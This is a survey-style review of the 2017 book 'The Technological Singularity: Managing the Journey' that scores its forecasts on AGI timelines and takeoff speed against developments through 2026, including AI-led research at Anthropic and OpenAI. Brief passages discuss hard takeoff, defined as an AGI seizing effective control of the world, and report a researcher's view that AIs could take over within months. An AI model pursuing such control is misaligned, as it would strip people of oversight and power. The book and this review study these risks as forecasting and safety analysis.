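# The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey (2017): its forecasts and how they have fared

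## The book, its contributors and what they mean by a singularity

A technological singularity is a point in the future, usually the arrival of machines smarter than people, beyond which existing ways of predicting events fail. *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey* (2017) is a collection of essays about that point and what people could do before they reach it. Springer published the 261-page book in its Frontiers Collection in May 2017, and a paperback followed a year later. The editors, Victor Callaghan, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong, wanted to go beyond philosophical discussion and give a detailed account of the risks and of "the possible actions that society and technologists can take".

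Two other terms appear throughout the book. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Superintelligence means an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Several contributors focus mostly on the gap between the two and how long a machine would take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

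The book had a predecessor in the same series, *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart edited. It carries a 2012 copyright, though Springer released it in April 2013. Its editors asked computer scientists, physicists, philosophers and economists whether forecasts of a singularity had any scientific merit. They gave one of the volume's four parts to sceptics and printed short critical replies to most of the essays.

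In May 2013 Eden, Callaghan and Miller posted a *Call for Contributions* to a second volume, with the working title "A Pragmatic Perspective". The question had shifted from whether a singularity would happen to what would follow if it did. They wanted essays on the consequences for humankind and on plausible pathways, and they particularly welcomed contributions from economics, business, history, politics and psychology. Full essays were due in September 2013 and the book at the end of 2014. It came out about two and a half years late, by which time Eden was no longer an editor and Yampolskiy and Armstrong had joined. The delay matters when scoring the book's forecasts, because an argument published in 2017 may go back to a 2013 draft. Another drawback, which came with the change of question, is that the new volume has no sceptics' part and no printed replies.

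Callaghan was a professor of computer science at the University of Essex, where he had founded research groups in robotics and intelligent environments. Miller taught economics at Smith College, had a doctorate and a law degree, and had written *Singularity Rising*. Yampolskiy directed the Cyber Security Lab at the University of Louisville and had written *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach*. Armstrong was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied very large risks. He worked on decision theory, how an AI might learn human values, and when expert predictions deserve trust. Some contributors had also written for the earlier volume, *The Singularity Hypothesis*. Steinhart's list of its contents includes Miller's essay on the incentives of a business that might bring about a singularity, an essay on AGI that Yampolskiy co-wrote, and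 Jordi Vallverdú's reply to other authors. Vallverdú also has a chapter in the 2017 book.

### The fourteen chapters

Armstrong's introduction precedes the three parts. Part I, on risks and responses, has two chapters by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy. They reworked their survey of proposals for dealing with AGI risk, which they first issued in 2013 and then published in *Physica Scripta* in 2015. The chapter on responses takes up about sixty pages, nearly a quarter of the book.

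Part II, "Managing the Singularity Journey", has nine chapters and is much more mixed. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein propose a technical research agenda for aligning machine intelligence with human interests. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum apply risk analysis to research that could lead to superintelligence. Andrew Majot and Yampolskiy ask whether recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses its improved abilities to improve its own design, would run into diminishing returns. Kent Peacock writes about energy and complexity. All of these concern how fast machines could improve or what to do about the danger, so later events can count for or against them.

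The other five chapters of Part II make no testable forecasts. In *How change agencies can affect our path towards a singularity* (2017), Ping Zheng and Mohammed-Asif Akhmad study the people and organizations that steer a technology, including researchers, entrepreneurs and governments. They argue that interactions among these agents will determine whether the path leads to a "singularity event" or possibly to an "anti-singularity event". The topic is reasonable to study, but either outcome would fit their thesis.

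Juan Durán asks whether computer simulations could amount to a singularity within the empirical sciences. For that, he says, the computer has to enhance human cognitive capacities, which he thinks is fairly unproblematic, and displace people from the centre of producing knowledge. Simulations could displace people only if they were reliable without human help, which means representing their target accurately and computing without errors. Most of his analysis therefore concerns the methods scientists use to verify and validate simulations, and he takes care to leave human agents out of it.

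David Koepsell's chapter is about whether anyone could patent the singularity, and about other puzzles that converging technologies pose for intellectual property. He had already written on the subject in *Innovation and Nanotechnology* (2011), whose subtitle includes the phrase "the End of Intellectual Property". Vallverdú writes about the emotional side of what he calls post-cognitive singularities. Graham Clarke, whose publications at the University of Essex are largely about the psychoanalyst Ronald Fairbairn, takes a psychoanalytic approach in a chapter subtitled "Why We Cannot Do Without Auxiliary Constructions".

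Part III is Miller's. In one chapter he reflects on the journey, and in another, "Singularity Blog Insights", he reprints four blog posts. The printed contents list gives only his name for that second chapter, but in an earlier version Callaghan and colleagues also credited the bloggers: the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Armstrong, the psychiatrist Scott Siskind and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The appendix reprints the oldest text in the book, a 1993 essay on the singularity by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. He had presented it that March at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored.

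The earlier contents list also differs in its wording for Barrett and Baum's chapter, which was then about the "Artificial General Intelligence" research and development process. In print, this became "Artificial Superintelligence", which is a different thing by the definitions above. Barrett and Baum may have had a good reason for the change, but it suggests how easily even people who used these terms professionally switched between them.

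The book's reception was modest. Booksellers quote G. R. Mayforth's May 2018 notice in *Computing Reviews*, which found "a wealth of information" in *The Technological Singularity* and praised its editors for presenting all sides of the AGI issue. Publishers choose such extracts to sell books, and the praise for all-round coverage is hard to reconcile with the book's lack of sceptics. The 2012 volume had drawn more attention and more pointed comments. Its editors collected reviews on the *Singularity Hypotheses* blog, including some from the computer scientists Terry Winograd and Murray Shanahan. Harold Linstone, who edited a journal on technological forecasting, thought the sceptical part the most provocative. David Wood, who chaired a group of futurists in London, complained that the contributors often failed to address one another's arguments. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski attributed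 some of the trouble to the word "singularity", which he said had become a buzzword that some people used for superhuman AI and others for human beings who turn themselves into something more.

### Which singularity?

The 2017 book does not settle what "singularity" means. Armstrong's *Introduction to the Technological Singularity* (2017) analyses the "varying and ambiguous ways" in which people use the term. Vinge popularised it in a 1983 opinion piece and a 1993 essay, and for him its essence was superhuman intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, gave it a wider sense in his 2005 best-seller. His definition, as quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, is a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it alters people's lives irreversibly. Taken literally, this definition could be met without the superhuman intelligence that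 Vinge's requires.

The clearest classification of these meanings comes from "Three Major Singularity Schools" (Yudkowsky, 2007), a short essay published ten years before the book. Yudkowsky divided views of a singularity into accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. For each school, he distinguished a fairly modest core claim from a bolder strong claim.

The core claim of accelerating change is that people intuitively expect about as much change ahead as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technological change speeds up because new technology helps produce more. The strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as an advocate.

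The event horizon school is Vinge's, and Yudkowsky considers it the original meaning of "singularity." Humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for the last hundred thousand years, and human brains produced everything people have built. Once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes different in kind. The school's strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about a world run by smarter minds, just as you could not know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move unless you played chess at its level.

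Yudkowsky credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to the statistician I. J. Good and to himself. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence would let the smarter minds design the next improvement. In the strong version, this works like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit. If the average were below one, the process would die out. The rise in intelligence need not follow a smooth curve.

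Yudkowsky's main point is that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, extending Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts the strong event horizon, under which nobody can predict that far ahead. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, under which progress would leave the old curve once the thinking ran at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Yudkowsky spells out only this clash. The event horizon and the explosion look easier to combine, although predicting that the explosion ends in superintelligence already means predicting something beyond the event horizon.

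Yudkowsky also judged the many other definitions in circulation by whether they offered a thesis with premises and conclusions. An old FAQ of the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, had defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky objected that nothing follows from this definition, and asked why the moment would be interesting. He belonged to one of the three schools, so he was not a neutral judge, but the distinction between core and strong claims is just as useful to someone who belongs to none of them.

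Eden (2016), by contrast, concluded in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, written after his work on the first volume, that a singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This definition is coherent if it combines only the core claims of the different schools. Combining their strong claims would produce the kind of mixture that had annoyed Yudkowsky. The definition also usefully excludes some kinds of progress, such as faster gadgets alone. Eden still thought it necessary to ask whether a speaker meant a singularity through artificial intelligence or through the amplification of human intelligence.

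Another response is to avoid the word, as Nick Bostrom did in *Superintelligence* (2014). In its opening chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, he sets aside "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of" the singularity. Armstrong keeps the word in his title, but his argument hardly depends on it. He holds that a "human comparable" AI could become extremely powerful by one of several plausible routes, some of which do not require superintelligence. If he is right, the danger can begin well before anything that Vinge or Eden would call a singularity. Durán's chapter instead stretches the term to cover the possibility that simulations could push scientists out of the centre of research without any AGI.

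Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on what "singularity" means. A laboratory might, for example, build a machine in 2029 that equals people at every intellectual task but surpasses them at none, with no further progress for several years. Kurzweil would then have been right about human-level AI, which he expects in 2029, but his singularity would not yet be due, because *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set it for 2045. Vinge would have been wrong. In notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he described creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension" and stood by a range of dates that ends in 2030, and this machine would only equal humans. A strict believer in the intelligence explosion would count the years without progress as evidence against the theory, whatever the date. Armstrong would say that the dangerous part had already begun.

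## When human-level AI would arrive: the book's dates and its doubts about dates

The book's oldest and most exact forecast is in its appendix, in Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The essay contains two statements about timing that are easy to confuse. In the abstract, Vinge wrote that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", which gives a deadline of 2023. Later he gave a range for the event itself, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, and Vinge did not want a forecast whose deadline moved later as time passed.

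The 2023 deadline has passed. Just before giving his range, Vinge wrote that he expected superhuman intelligence itself within the thirty years, and that was wrong. The abstract's claim that the means to create it would exist by then is harder to judge. Someone could argue that the chips and methods behind today's systems already existed by 2023, and that only more money and computing power were missing. This is a generous reading, but Vinge gave no test for having "the means", so nothing rules it out. His range could still prove right, because the event did not come before 2005 and four years of the range remain.

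Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his thirty-year forecast largely on hardware's steady improvement. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely much easier than building AI from scratch, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. So far that guess looks wrong, since most of the recent progress has been in AI.

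Vinge expected the software for self-aware machines to take many false starts, so that they would arrive only once computers were substantially more powerful than brains. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he cites thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Such comparisons are loose because estimates of the brain's power vary widely. A note in Sotala and Yampolskiy's chapter on risks gives the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of about a hundred trillion operations per second and Bostrom's, which was a thousand times higher. In June 2016 the fastest supercomputer was well above the first figure but below the second.

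Unusually for a forecaster, Vinge also described what people would see if no singularity were coming. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". The period would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. If a singularity were coming, he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs and talk of the singularity to become commonplace. This second picture is much closer to 2026. That November, even a news site for US government technology staff ran a piece, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), with a headline about superintelligence possibly arriving the next year.

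### Twenty to one hundred years

Sotala and Yampolskiy are more cautious. They report that many researchers expect humanity to create AGI within the next twenty to one hundred years. This range summarises other people's arguments and does not come from a model of their own. It runs from 2033 to 2113 if counted from 2013, when their survey first appeared, or from 2037 to 2117 if counted from the book's publication in 2017.

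Either way, the range has not yet begun, so only an early arrival could have refuted it by now. Whether an early arrival would refute it depends on how one reads "within". AGI in 2029 would fall outside the range if it is a window. But the range could also be a collection of deadlines, with some researchers saying "within twenty years" and others "within a hundred", and AGI in 2029 would meet all of them. The window is the more useful reading because the deadlines imply almost nothing about the near future, though a window eighty years wide is still little help for planning.

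### Armstrong's case against trusting dates

In the book's first chapter, Armstrong argues that experts have a poor record of predicting AI, and that there are solid theoretical reasons for this. The evidence comes from Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, which used a database of 257 AI predictions made from the 1950s onwards. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected them at the Singularity Institute. Of the 257 predictions, 95 included a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single "median" date to compare them.

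The predicted dates contradicted one another badly. Experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like old predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular beliefs about these predictions. They found no support in the data for the belief that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They did find evidence for the belief that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away, since dates that far ahead were the most common among experts and non-experts alike.

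Their theoretical argument is that forecasting AI is a task poorly suited to expertise. People develop good judgment when their work has certain features, above all quick feedback. A weather forecaster finds out tomorrow whether today's forecast was right and can adjust. Someone who predicts in 1970 that human-level AI will take twenty years gets feedback only once, in 1990, and may have left the field by then. Knowing a great deal about how to build AI does not make up for this, because predicting when it will arrive is a different skill.

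*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) followed this up with five case studies. The organisers of the Dartmouth conference expected fast progress in AI. By every reasonable measure they should have been more reliable than Hubert Dreyfus, a critic from outside the field, but Dreyfus turned out to be right. Volunteers who checked Kurzweil's older predictions found them surprisingly good, but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

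Armstrong and colleagues trusted explicit models more than judgement. They proposed testing models that simply extend a pattern by imagining that history had gone a little differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. Robin Hanson's model, which predicts the next great economic revolution from the dates of earlier ones, does badly on this test, since farming or industry could easily have started at other times. Moore's law does well, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it. This gives some support to Vinge, who relied on the same kind of trend, but not to his further step from faster chips to smarter machines.

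The 95 dates in the database contradict one another, so a typical forecaster deserves little trust, but it is unclear from this which dates are wrong. A forecast made in 2012 that AI was 15 to 25 years away points to 2027 to 2037, so it can't be judged yet. If AGI arrives in 2031, people who made that forecast will have been right, but that would be little evidence of skill, because people who made the same kind of guess in the 1970s were wrong. Forecasters' poor record is also no evidence that AI is far away. Armstrong would agree, since he warns in the same chapter against treating uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing.

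Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives newer evidence on whether experts differ from everybody else. He scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who had read company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. He also judges his own forecasts from March 2025 to have been too slow.

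This counts against the claim that experts do no better than others, at least for forecasts over a year or two, but it doesn't affect the claim about distant dates. Over 18 months, people can see test results and correct their forecasts, feedback that the 1970s forecasters lacked. It is also hard to give the company leaders much credit, because people who always expect fast progress will score well whenever progress is fast, as it was during Todd's 18 months.

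### Aaronson's centuries and millennia

Scott Aaronson is the most sceptical writer in the book on dates. His 2008 blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, which Miller reprints, responded to Kurzweil's 2005 book. Aaronson agreed that the future Kurzweil described was compatible with the laws of physics and would mostly be welcome, but he doubted that it would arrive before 2045 or even before 2300. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

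He gave five reasons for not spending his life on the subject. The most important was that there were much easier questions that nobody could answer yet. He treated P versus NP, the great open problem of his own field, the same way. It asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. His second reason was that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. Third, other people were already working on the singularity and doing it well. The fourth reason was the Doomsday Argument, a probabilistic argument that humanity may be nearer its end than its beginning. Fifth, his own modest experience of AI research had left him with the impression that the field was exciting but had a very long way to go.

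Only the first and the last of these bear much on the date. The third explains how Aaronson chose to spend his time, and the Doomsday Argument is a reason for pessimism about humanity's future in general. The first is also weaker than it looks, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment under the post. If nobody knows how to build AI, nobody knows how long it will take, including the people who say centuries. He thought Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of the solution for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off.

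Yudkowsky was right about that, but in the same comment he wrongly dismissed Moore's law as useless for predicting AI, because he thought the timing depended on fundamental breakthroughs. In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), Aaronson observed that the great advances had instead come from making neural networks bigger, which neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected. Bigger networks need more computing power, so Vinge's reliance on hardware to predict AI has held up better than Yudkowsky's dismissal of it.

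Aaronson also criticized his own reasoning in that post. He had told Yudkowsky in 2009 that human-level AI might plausibly take thousands of years, and he had believed that this was radical uncertainty. He now saw that he had demanded proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from those who expected things to stay as they were. He still did not know what would come next, including whether language models would soon level off and never produce fundamentally new ideas, as many of his colleagues expected.

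### What the mathematics of 2026 settles

By September 2026 Aaronson had an answer. He wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the singularity "has already started" and is merely very unevenly distributed. His test was whether his younger self, sent the recent news twenty years earlier, would have recognised the beginning of a singularity. That news included OpenAI's solution of one form of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The result shows that the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down in finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it. The approach originated with the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and the case without an outside force remained open.

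Much more followed within weeks. *The Mathocalypse* (2026) is Aaronson's account of the day in October when OpenAI released 372 results at once. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards such a proof for as long as he had known her. A proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers and related patterns, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had obtained it from the company's models, together with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

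In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls that someone at dinner asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that one could no longer be sure of such things, and the next morning he heard about the apparent proof. This is only an anecdote, but it fits Armstrong's view of timeline predictions rather well.

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. It was therefore the sort of easier question that he had said in 2008 he wanted answered first. P versus NP itself was still open, and he put the chance that P and NP differ at 96%. He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% in October,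 after AI refuted a stronger conjecture about how hard such problems are.

These results refute the idea that language models can only rearrange old material. Moshkovitz found that the Unique Games proof depends on a bizarre new code, unlike those people had tried before. But the results may not amount to human-level AI, because the book's AGI has to cope with a wide range of tasks. Mathematics is unusual in that a machine can use Lean to check at once whether a proof works, and few other jobs have such a test. Even within mathematics, proving things is only part of the work. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to treating mathematicians as spectators of what will happen to their field. Aaronson, who hosted the piece, describes deciding which mathematics is interesting as a final stronghold for people.

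One part of Aaronson's old post has held up. He refused to believe that advanced AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. He argued that any computer beyond a certain threshold can simulate any other, only more slowly, so people could still follow the machines "in extreme slow motion". People have indeed been slow to understand the 372 proofs. In early October hardly anyone understood any of them. A month later, Moshkovitz gave a three-hour public lecture on the Unique Games proof, after studying it with several colleagues and with help from an AI. She did not get as far as the part that shows why the new code works. Aaronson posted the lecture on his blog along with *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026).

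His guess of centuries or millennia has fared much worse. He has abandoned it himself, and there seems to be little reason to return to it. Under a strict definition of human-level AI, though, nothing has refuted it, and nothing could have by 2026.

### The newest forecasts

Forecasts from 2026 still differ by decades, partly because the forecasters mean different things by AGI. Lee (2026) compares three of these forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean-language article whose title asks whether the prediction "AGI 2027" can be scored. That prediction comes from the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October without defining AGI. Benaich did score his ten predictions from the year before, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

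LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a much stricter standard. To count as AGI, a system must outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date was 2050. LEAP collected the answers in April and May 2026, before the mathematical results of the autumn, so the figure may be out of date. Todd also found forecasts by experts and superforecasters too slow.

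The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, avoids the word AGI and instead defines a series of milestones. One is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August, the same three forecasters listed serious weaknesses in their method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). For example, they said it was unclear how long a task an AI would have to complete to count as an automated coder. They added a second method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up human programmers.

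The dates had moved again by November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress much. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their forecasts because of a new estimate by the evaluator METR of how much AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic. They also gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that an AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

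The group publishes its model, checks it against new measurements every few months and changes its mind when they disagree. This is close to what Armstrong and his co-authors asked for, though a sceptic could take these jumps as more proof that nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive. The best objection to the 2027 date seems to be in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and still thinks they are evidence about the automation of AI research, but denies that they are evidence about the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that excels at everything. That step may need data from fields outside AI research, which could take a long time to collect. So far nobody has the measurements to answer this objection.

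Other well-known forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

If Patel is right, Vinge's range will have held after 37 years. Sotala and Yampolskiy's range will hold only if AI develops more slowly. The LEAP panel's 2050 falls well within it, but an AI that matched top experts at nearly everything in 2027 would arrive six years before the range begins, or ten years before if the range is counted from the book's publication.

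## How fast machines could improve themselves: takeoff, diminishing returns and energy

A machine that matched people at everything might overtake them within weeks or only after decades, and plans for keeping it safe depend heavily on how long it takes. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, the open-access survey behind their chapters in the book, distinguish a soft takeoff from a hard one. In a soft takeoff, AGIs become far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. In a hard takeoff, an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. The terms come from Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel, who had defined a hard takeoff as taking months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy lengthened the period because they thought a few years might also be too little time for society to react. The longer period makes sense for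 planning, but it also makes a forecast of a hard takeoff more likely to come true.

### Three routes to a hard takeoff

One route, which doesn't require an AGI smarter than a person, is a hardware overhang. Computers keep getting cheaper while nobody knows how to write the software for AGI. When somebody works it out, there is already enough hardware to run thousands or millions of copies, possibly thinking much faster than people. Owners can copy every improvement to all the machines at once, so AGIs take over more and more jobs and people come to depend on them.

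In a speed explosion, AGIs design faster computers and then run on them, so they need less time to design the next generation. If an AGI that starts at human speed takes two years to develop the first generation, and each generation doubles its speed, the next ones take one year, six months and so on. However many generations there are, they all fit within four years. Physical limits would eventually stop the process. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the process can only go fast if machines also do much of the manufacturing, since otherwise the AGI has to wait for people to build its chips.

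The third route is the intelligence explosion, in which AGIs design smarter machines, not just faster ones. Yudkowsky expected this because a mind that could edit itself could become better at making further improvements. Natural selection, by contrast, made people more intelligent without itself changing much, and people have never been able to rewrite the basic workings of their own brains. J. Storrs Hall objected that a lone AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to spend all its effort on improving itself, but he still thought that a community of AGIs trading with one another could leave people behind.

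The overhang argument depends on computers that rival the brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy put the fastest computer of June 2016 at 10¹⁶ operations per second, between Moravec's estimate for the brain (10¹⁴) and Bostrom's (10¹⁷). China's Sunway TaihuLight led that month's Top500 supercomputer ranking, at 9.3 × 10¹⁶ on the standard test. The book's figure is about nine times too low, probably because Sotala and Yampolskiy kept the exponent and dropped the 9.3. The machine's theoretical peak was slightly above Bostrom's estimate. The American machine El Capitan, which took first place in November 2024, reached 1.7 × 10¹⁸, or 17 times Bostrom's estimate. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that computer and brain operations are not directly comparable, but by their own figures hardware stopped being the obstacle years ago.

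The overhang they described did not quite happen. As Aaronson noted, the major advances came from making neural networks bigger, so better software arrived together with a demand for much more hardware, not as a clever program that suddenly put idle supercomputers to use. Part of the argument still holds, because training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has finished training can run a very large number of copies on the same machines. There is little sign yet of a speed explosion, because chip factories and power stations still take years to build. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about software.

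### When people are the bottleneck

Sotala and Yampolskiy also explain why a takeoff might look slow for a long time. As AGIs take over parts of AI development, those parts speed up, and the parts that still need people become bottlenecks. They compare this to Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers with several processors.

Suppose a project takes people one year. If they must still do a share h of the work and machines do the rest s times faster, the project takes h + (1 − h)/s years. However large s becomes, this never falls below h, so the speed-up is at most 1/h. The limit is 2 if people must do 50% of the work, 10 if they must do 10%, and 100 if they must do 1%.

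Sotala and Yampolskiy write that going from 50% human insight to 1% could make development "ninety-nine times faster". The correct factor is 50, because the limit on the speedup rises from 2 to 100. They may have been comparing the 1% project with one done entirely by people, since 100 times as fast is, strictly, 99 times faster. The error doesn't undermine their point. Cutting the human share from 50% to 25% raises the limit only from 2 to 4, while cutting it from 2% to 1% raises it from 50 to 100. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, so a company could automate half of its research without noticing a dramatic speedup.

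In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. If Claude had needed no people for that 26% and had given no help with the rest, the share of work still needing people, h, would be 74%, and the speed-up would be at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

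Neither condition holds. Claude worked under human supervision, so people still spent time on the work it led, which lowers the limit. It also helped with work that people led, which raises the limit. Anthropic's 26% also has a different base from Amdahl's h, which refers to the work as it stood before the machines arrived. The 26% is a share of the work done in August, which may include experiments that nobody would have bothered to run by hand.

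METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that 1.35 is too low. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7.

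The estimate is uncertain, however. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and the same calculation then gives 1.3, just under the supposed ceiling. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

The bottleneck is clearer in Anthropic's figures for code. The Decoder reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the real gain in productivity was unclear. A securities filing that Infobae covered in October put the increase at over 45 times for the third quarter, but nothing suggests that research as a whole sped up that much. If coding became 45 times faster, nothing else changed, and the overall pace doubled, then coding had originally been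 about half of the work. Human review of code had already become the constraint by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

OpenAI's progress is uneven in a similar way. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In October they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models. By Amdahl's reasoning, the weak spots matter most for the overall pace, as long as the research has to wait for them.

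### Do the returns diminish?

Amdahl's law is about how quickly people and machines can get through a given amount of research. In their chapter, Majot and Yampolskiy instead examine how much improvement the research yields, and argue that an AI able to improve itself would run into diminishing returns.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, had already given the simple example of a program that makes other programs run faster and is applied to itself. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. In Yudkowsky's analogy of a nuclear chain reaction, each gain sets off another only about 15% as large, so the reaction dies out.

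In the same paper, though, Yampolskiy distinguished such programs from truly recursively self-improving systems, which also get better at improving themselves. In theory, these systems escape diminishing returns because they can replace their whole approach several times. He knew of no working software of this kind, and he left open whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself. The chapter with Majot is therefore closer to the sceptics' position than his own paper of two years earlier.

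*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues the sceptics' case, comparing research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Drug companies got over forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after inflation. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because chip makers kept adding people and money, while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad expects AI researchers to have the same trouble, because the difficulty lies in the problems and would remain if machines did the research.

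Thorstad also works out how much growth a singularity requires. Its advocates usually have in mind a machine at least a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as a person. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows that much in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model with the same kind of curve, which predicted an infinite human population by 2026.

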